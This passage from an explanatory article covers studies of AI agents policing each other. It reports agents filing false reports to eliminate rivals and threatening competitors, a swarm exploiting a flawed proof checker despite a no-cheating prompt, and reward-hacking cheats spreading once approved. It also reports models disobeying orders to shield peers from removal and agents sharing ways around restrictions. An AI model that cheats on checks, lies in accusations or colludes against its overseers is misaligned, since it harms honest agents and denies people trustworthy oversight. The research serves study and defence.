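The rules came from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Each agent's prompt contained the rules for its setting, a statement that the agent was responsible for reporting violations, and a warning that a report could get its target banned. Reporting was free, and a banned agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

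Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. In the main version, the researchers produced them by fine-tuning Qwen3-Next-80B, or training it further, on a small set of examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which involved advertising, chatbots or fish. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The good agents received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code.

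In other versions, the bad agents were bad because of their prompts. One prompt told them to win at all costs, another hinted that they could use enforcement to eliminate competitors, and the most explicit told them to do so by filing false reports.

### When every report leads to removal

The simplest enforcement rule removed every agent that anyone reported. Under this rule, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports on social media and in the chatbot contest. The rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones, so it mainly shrank the group. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same training.

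In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents reported mostly accurately, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to self-interest. The lake holds at most 3,000 fish and replaces at most 225 a round. Twenty agents that each take the maximum would empty it in two rounds, so removing the greediest fishers protects the later catches of everyone else, including agents indifferent to the rules. On social media, an agent gains about as much from the removal of an honest competitor as from the removal of a dishonest one. If all 64 users vote, 16 agents average 4 votes each, and removing any one of them raises the average for the rest to about 4.3.

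This explanation fits the chatbot contest less well. Removing an average opponent does not change an agent's chance of winning its next match, so an agent benefits only from reporting a stronger one. The prompt may have encouraged false reports, because it reminded agents in a single sentence to consider both their place on the leaderboard and whether to report their last opponent. But good agents received the same reminder, so the reminder alone cannot explain why bad agents lied more.

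The agents' written reasoning gives some direct evidence of motive. One bad agent on social media decided to report a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Bad agents connected reporting with competition much more often than good ones did. In rare cases, they also threatened competitors or asked other agents to join in reporting a third. Such requests could undermine any rule that treats several reports as stronger evidence than one.

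Agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt filed only modestly more false reports than good agents on social media and in the chatbot contest, but in the fishery they accused others so indiscriminately that the simulation effectively ended within three rounds. Ye and Steinhardt take the contrast with the fine-tuned agents as further evidence that the fine-tuned agents chose their reports strategically. But the two kinds of bad agent also ran on different variants of Qwen3-Next, one of them a reasoning model, which may explain part of the contrast.

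Some of the reports counted as false were probably true. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to decide who had broken the rules, and it missed between 20 and 24 per cent of the violators that a more thorough judge found. Since this affected reports by both good and bad agents, it is unlikely to account for the large gap between the two groups.

### Five rules for handling a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules for what the central body should do with a report.

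| Rule | What happens to the accused | What happens to the reporter if the report fails |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Immediate removal | Nothing, since nobody checks |
| Checked | Removal if a checker confirms the violation | Nothing |
| Backfire | Removal if a checker confirms the violation | Removal |
| RepVote | A check once the reports carry enough weight, then removal if confirmed | Its later reports carry less weight |
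| EscRepVote | As under RepVote | Its later reports lose weight faster with every failure |

The checker was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model chosen because it takes little compute to run. It received the accused agent's recent actions but not its private reasoning, and the report failed unless the checker judged a violation certain. Backfire is a harsher version of the fine for unproven accusations in Ng and Shen's market.

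Checking accusations doesn't stop abuse on its own, because agents can repeat false accusations until the checker wrongly confirms one. If the checker wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false accusations, an honest agent that faces one in each of 15 rounds has a 54 per cent chance of removal. If the central body checks only two of those accusations and ignores the rest, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. RepVote and EscRepVote reduce the number of checks by ignoring reports from agents whose earlier reports failed.

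### How the reliability score works

Both rules give each agent a reliability score

ρ = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + F)

where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and *F* is the weight of those that failed. Under RepVote, each failure adds 1 to *F*. Under EscRepVote, the first failure adds *k*, the second 2*k*, the third 3*k* and so on. An agent that has never reported anyone starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two good reports and one bad one.

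After two failed reports, an agent's reliability under RepVote is 2 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.4. Under EscRepVote with *k* = 3, the failures add 3 and 6 to the denominator, so its reliability is 2 ÷ (3 + 9), or about 0.17.

| The agent's record | RepVote | EscRepVote (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 failed | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 failed | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 2 failed, 4 confirmed | 0.67 | 0.38 |
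| 10 failed, 10 confirmed | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused. When the score reaches 2/3, the checker examines the case and the score returns to zero. A newcomer's reliability is high enough for one report to trigger a check. If no other agent reports the target, an agent with a reliability of 0.4 has to report it twice, and one with a reliability of 0.17 has to report it four times.

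EscRepVote is designed to stop an agent from preserving its reputation by mixing true reports with lies. If half of an agent's reports fail, its reliability under RepVote stays close to 0.5 indefinitely. Tripling the weight of every failure would only lower that level to 0.25. Under EscRepVote's escalating penalties, the score keeps falling towards zero.

The same thing happens to an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes. If one in ten of its reports fails, perhaps because the checker could not recognise a subtle violation, its reliability under EscRepVote is 0.73 after ten reports, 0.36 after 100 and 0.22 after 200. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so they show little about how serious this would be. A permanent system would need to let old failures expire, but liars could then wait for theirs to expire and lie again.

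### Which rule worked best

Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules by the share of violators each one removed and the share of compliant agents it removed by mistake. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Setting and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
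| Social media, win at all costs | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
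| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No rule was best in all 12 settings, but EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of them and never scored below 1.77, so it is a sensible choice for an operator who does not know what kind of bad agent to expect. It also needed less checking than the Checked rule in eight settings.

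Backfire ranked first in five settings, more than any other rule, and in all five the bad agents' prompts encouraged false reports. Agents that constantly lie expose themselves when their reports fail. But among fine-tuned chatbots, Backfire did worse than random removal because it punished honest mistakes as severely as lies.

RepVote clearly outperformed EscRepVote among the fine-tuned fishers. The bad agents in that group mostly told the truth, so escalating penalties may have stopped them from making useful reports after a few of their reports failed.

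The score compares the removal rates of violators and good agents, so a slow rule that rarely removes good agents can score well while many violators remain. EscRepVote was slower than Backfire in some settings. On social media with win-at-all-costs agents, the two rules had removed about the same share of violators by the end, but Backfire had removed about twice as large a share of good agents.

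These results also provide little evidence about deterrence. Agents were not told in the prompt what would happen to a reporter whose report failed, and they received no feedback on whether the checker had confirmed their reports. The reputation rules therefore worked by filtering out lies rather than discouraging them. Agents that knew the formula might lie less, or they might save their lies for when they matter most. After ten confirmed reports and one failure, an agent's reliability under EscRepVote is still 0.75, high enough that its next accusation alone would trigger a check.

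Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that dividing agents into good and bad is artificial and that a sophisticated adversary could target the checker. This vulnerability would be serious because reliability scores only determine which cases the checker sees. If an agent tricks the checker into confirming a false report, its score will go up.

### One hundred agents and a faulty proof checker

The agents in these simulations had instructions to report violations, but in a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, some agents reported cheating without being asked. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. A program checked their proofs and closed each problem as soon as it had accepted one. Accepted proofs went into a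 library that every agent could read. The agents also had a public message board, private messages and a channel for reporting issues to the organisers.

The agents' prompt forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it and give no credit. They solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour. One agent then found a flaw that made the program accept worthless proofs. Others learned of it from the library and private messages, and within about 27 minutes they had claimed the remaining 34 problems.

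Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, gives the researchers' classification of the agents:

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitating | 9% |
| Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused to cheat and objected | 24% |
| Did not notice the cheating | 62% |

Most of the agents that knew about the flaw objected (24 of 38), but the 14 that cheated were enough to take every open problem before most of the group noticed.

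The agents that changed their minds had watched the program accept one false proof after another. Some concluded that the threat in their prompt was a bluff. They were also under pressure because problems closed once solved, so an agent could work for a long time on a genuine proof and lose the problem to one that had cheated in almost no time.

The objectors examined suspicious proofs, warned other agents in private or on the public board, and filed formal reports. One stopped working until the organisers restored the integrity of the contest. Others demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of their credit and reopen the problems, and several proposed repairs to the program. Some agents that had cheated also submitted repairs, though they had no immunity of the kind that a competition authority offers to cartel members who confess.

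None of this stopped the cheating, because objectors could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise another agent, and nobody read their reports while the contest was running. Under one of the rules above, a single report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, so a central body that followed it could have intervened within minutes.

However, the central body would have needed a better test of the proofs than the program the agents had already fooled. If it had used the same program to check the reports, it would have rejected them as false. Under EscRepVote, having two correct reports rejected would have cut an objector's reliability to 0.17.

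The objectors also had something to gain, because cheats were taking problems that honest agents wanted to solve. According to Kumari, one of the most active objectors found the false proofs after losing a difficult problem. The run therefore does not show whether agents would report cheating that did them no harm. The objectors may also have been influenced by concern about being observed, since at least one guessed that the contest was a test of its behaviour.

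The researchers propose rules that the agents help to make and sanctions that grow with repeated offences. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* traces these ideas to Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Here, the shared resource is the library, which loses its value when members fill it with false proofs.

The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports a further proposal, to give agents attractive communication channels that people can monitor. The researchers argue that agents without such channels will set up unmonitored ones. Clark describes an earlier incident that gives this some support, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

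The DeepMind run did not test any of these proposals. It showed that identical models under the same prompt can split into cheats and objectors, and that objections may achieve nothing when the objectors have no power, but it did not show how often either happens. The Next Web says the behaviour recurred in independent runs but gives no figures. A useful next experiment would repeat the contest in three versions: one where nobody reads the reports, one where an official acts on them, and one where agents can suspend a suspicious proof until somebody has checked it.

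### Warnings against an official approval

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 controlled experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that could be passed only by cheating, which the agents' instructions forbade. Agents could see code that their teammates had submitted, sometimes with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

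Warnings from honest agents worked well, but they lost most of their effect once the system had approved the cheat. In one experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, a single cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning in the team chat, only 12 cheated, and with two warnings only 2 did. In another experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning when the teammate's code had no label, but 82 per cent cheated after the same warning when a label showed that the system had accepted the code.

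This fits the DeepMind run, where the library displayed false proofs as accepted work. Agents seem to treat the central body's decision as stronger evidence of what is allowed than a peer's objection, or even their own instructions. An official mistake can therefore do more damage than the original cheat, and it is hard to undo. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent.

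Correct decisions did not prevent cheating either. A reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which was nearly always labelled as rejected. Even rejected code shows other agents how to pass the test. A central body would probably do better to hide such code than to label it, since only 4 per cent of agents cheated in teams whose record contained only honest submissions.

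The way a warning reaches other agents may matter too. A warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a separate experiment, an honest agent left a note above its own code in the shared record, and 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. The messages also differed in wording, which may explain some of the difference in results.

Warnings also helped in larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' work. One agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest work. After three further rounds, 30 per cent of the other agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent when they posted warnings. The honest agents followed a script, so the experiment measures the effect of warnings but not how often agents volunteer them.

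Models differ in how readily they report problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But reporting a faulty test is easier than accusing a teammate, because it doesn't harm another agent.

### Agents that say nothing

Agents can also fail to report one another because they want to protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models named in its abstract sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model from removal. This is a reason not to rely on peer reports alone. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) notes that some critics attribute such results to how the experiment was set up.

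A reliability score cannot detect this kind of leniency. An agent that sees a violation and says nothing keeps its initial score of 2/3, while an agent that reports in good faith risks a lower score whenever the checker disagrees. Silence is therefore safer for an agent that cares about its score and gains nothing from a violator's removal. Rewarding confirmed reports would change this, but it would also give agents another reason to make accusations.

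The central body can estimate how often agents fail to report violations by checking some agents at random, whether or not anyone has reported them. Suppose it checks 50 of 500 agents and finds ten violators, and peers had reported only four of them. Peers are then failing to report roughly 60 per cent of violators, and the whole group probably contains about 100. If the central body also knows which agents worked with the six unreported violators, it can check whether the same witnesses repeatedly fail to report violations.
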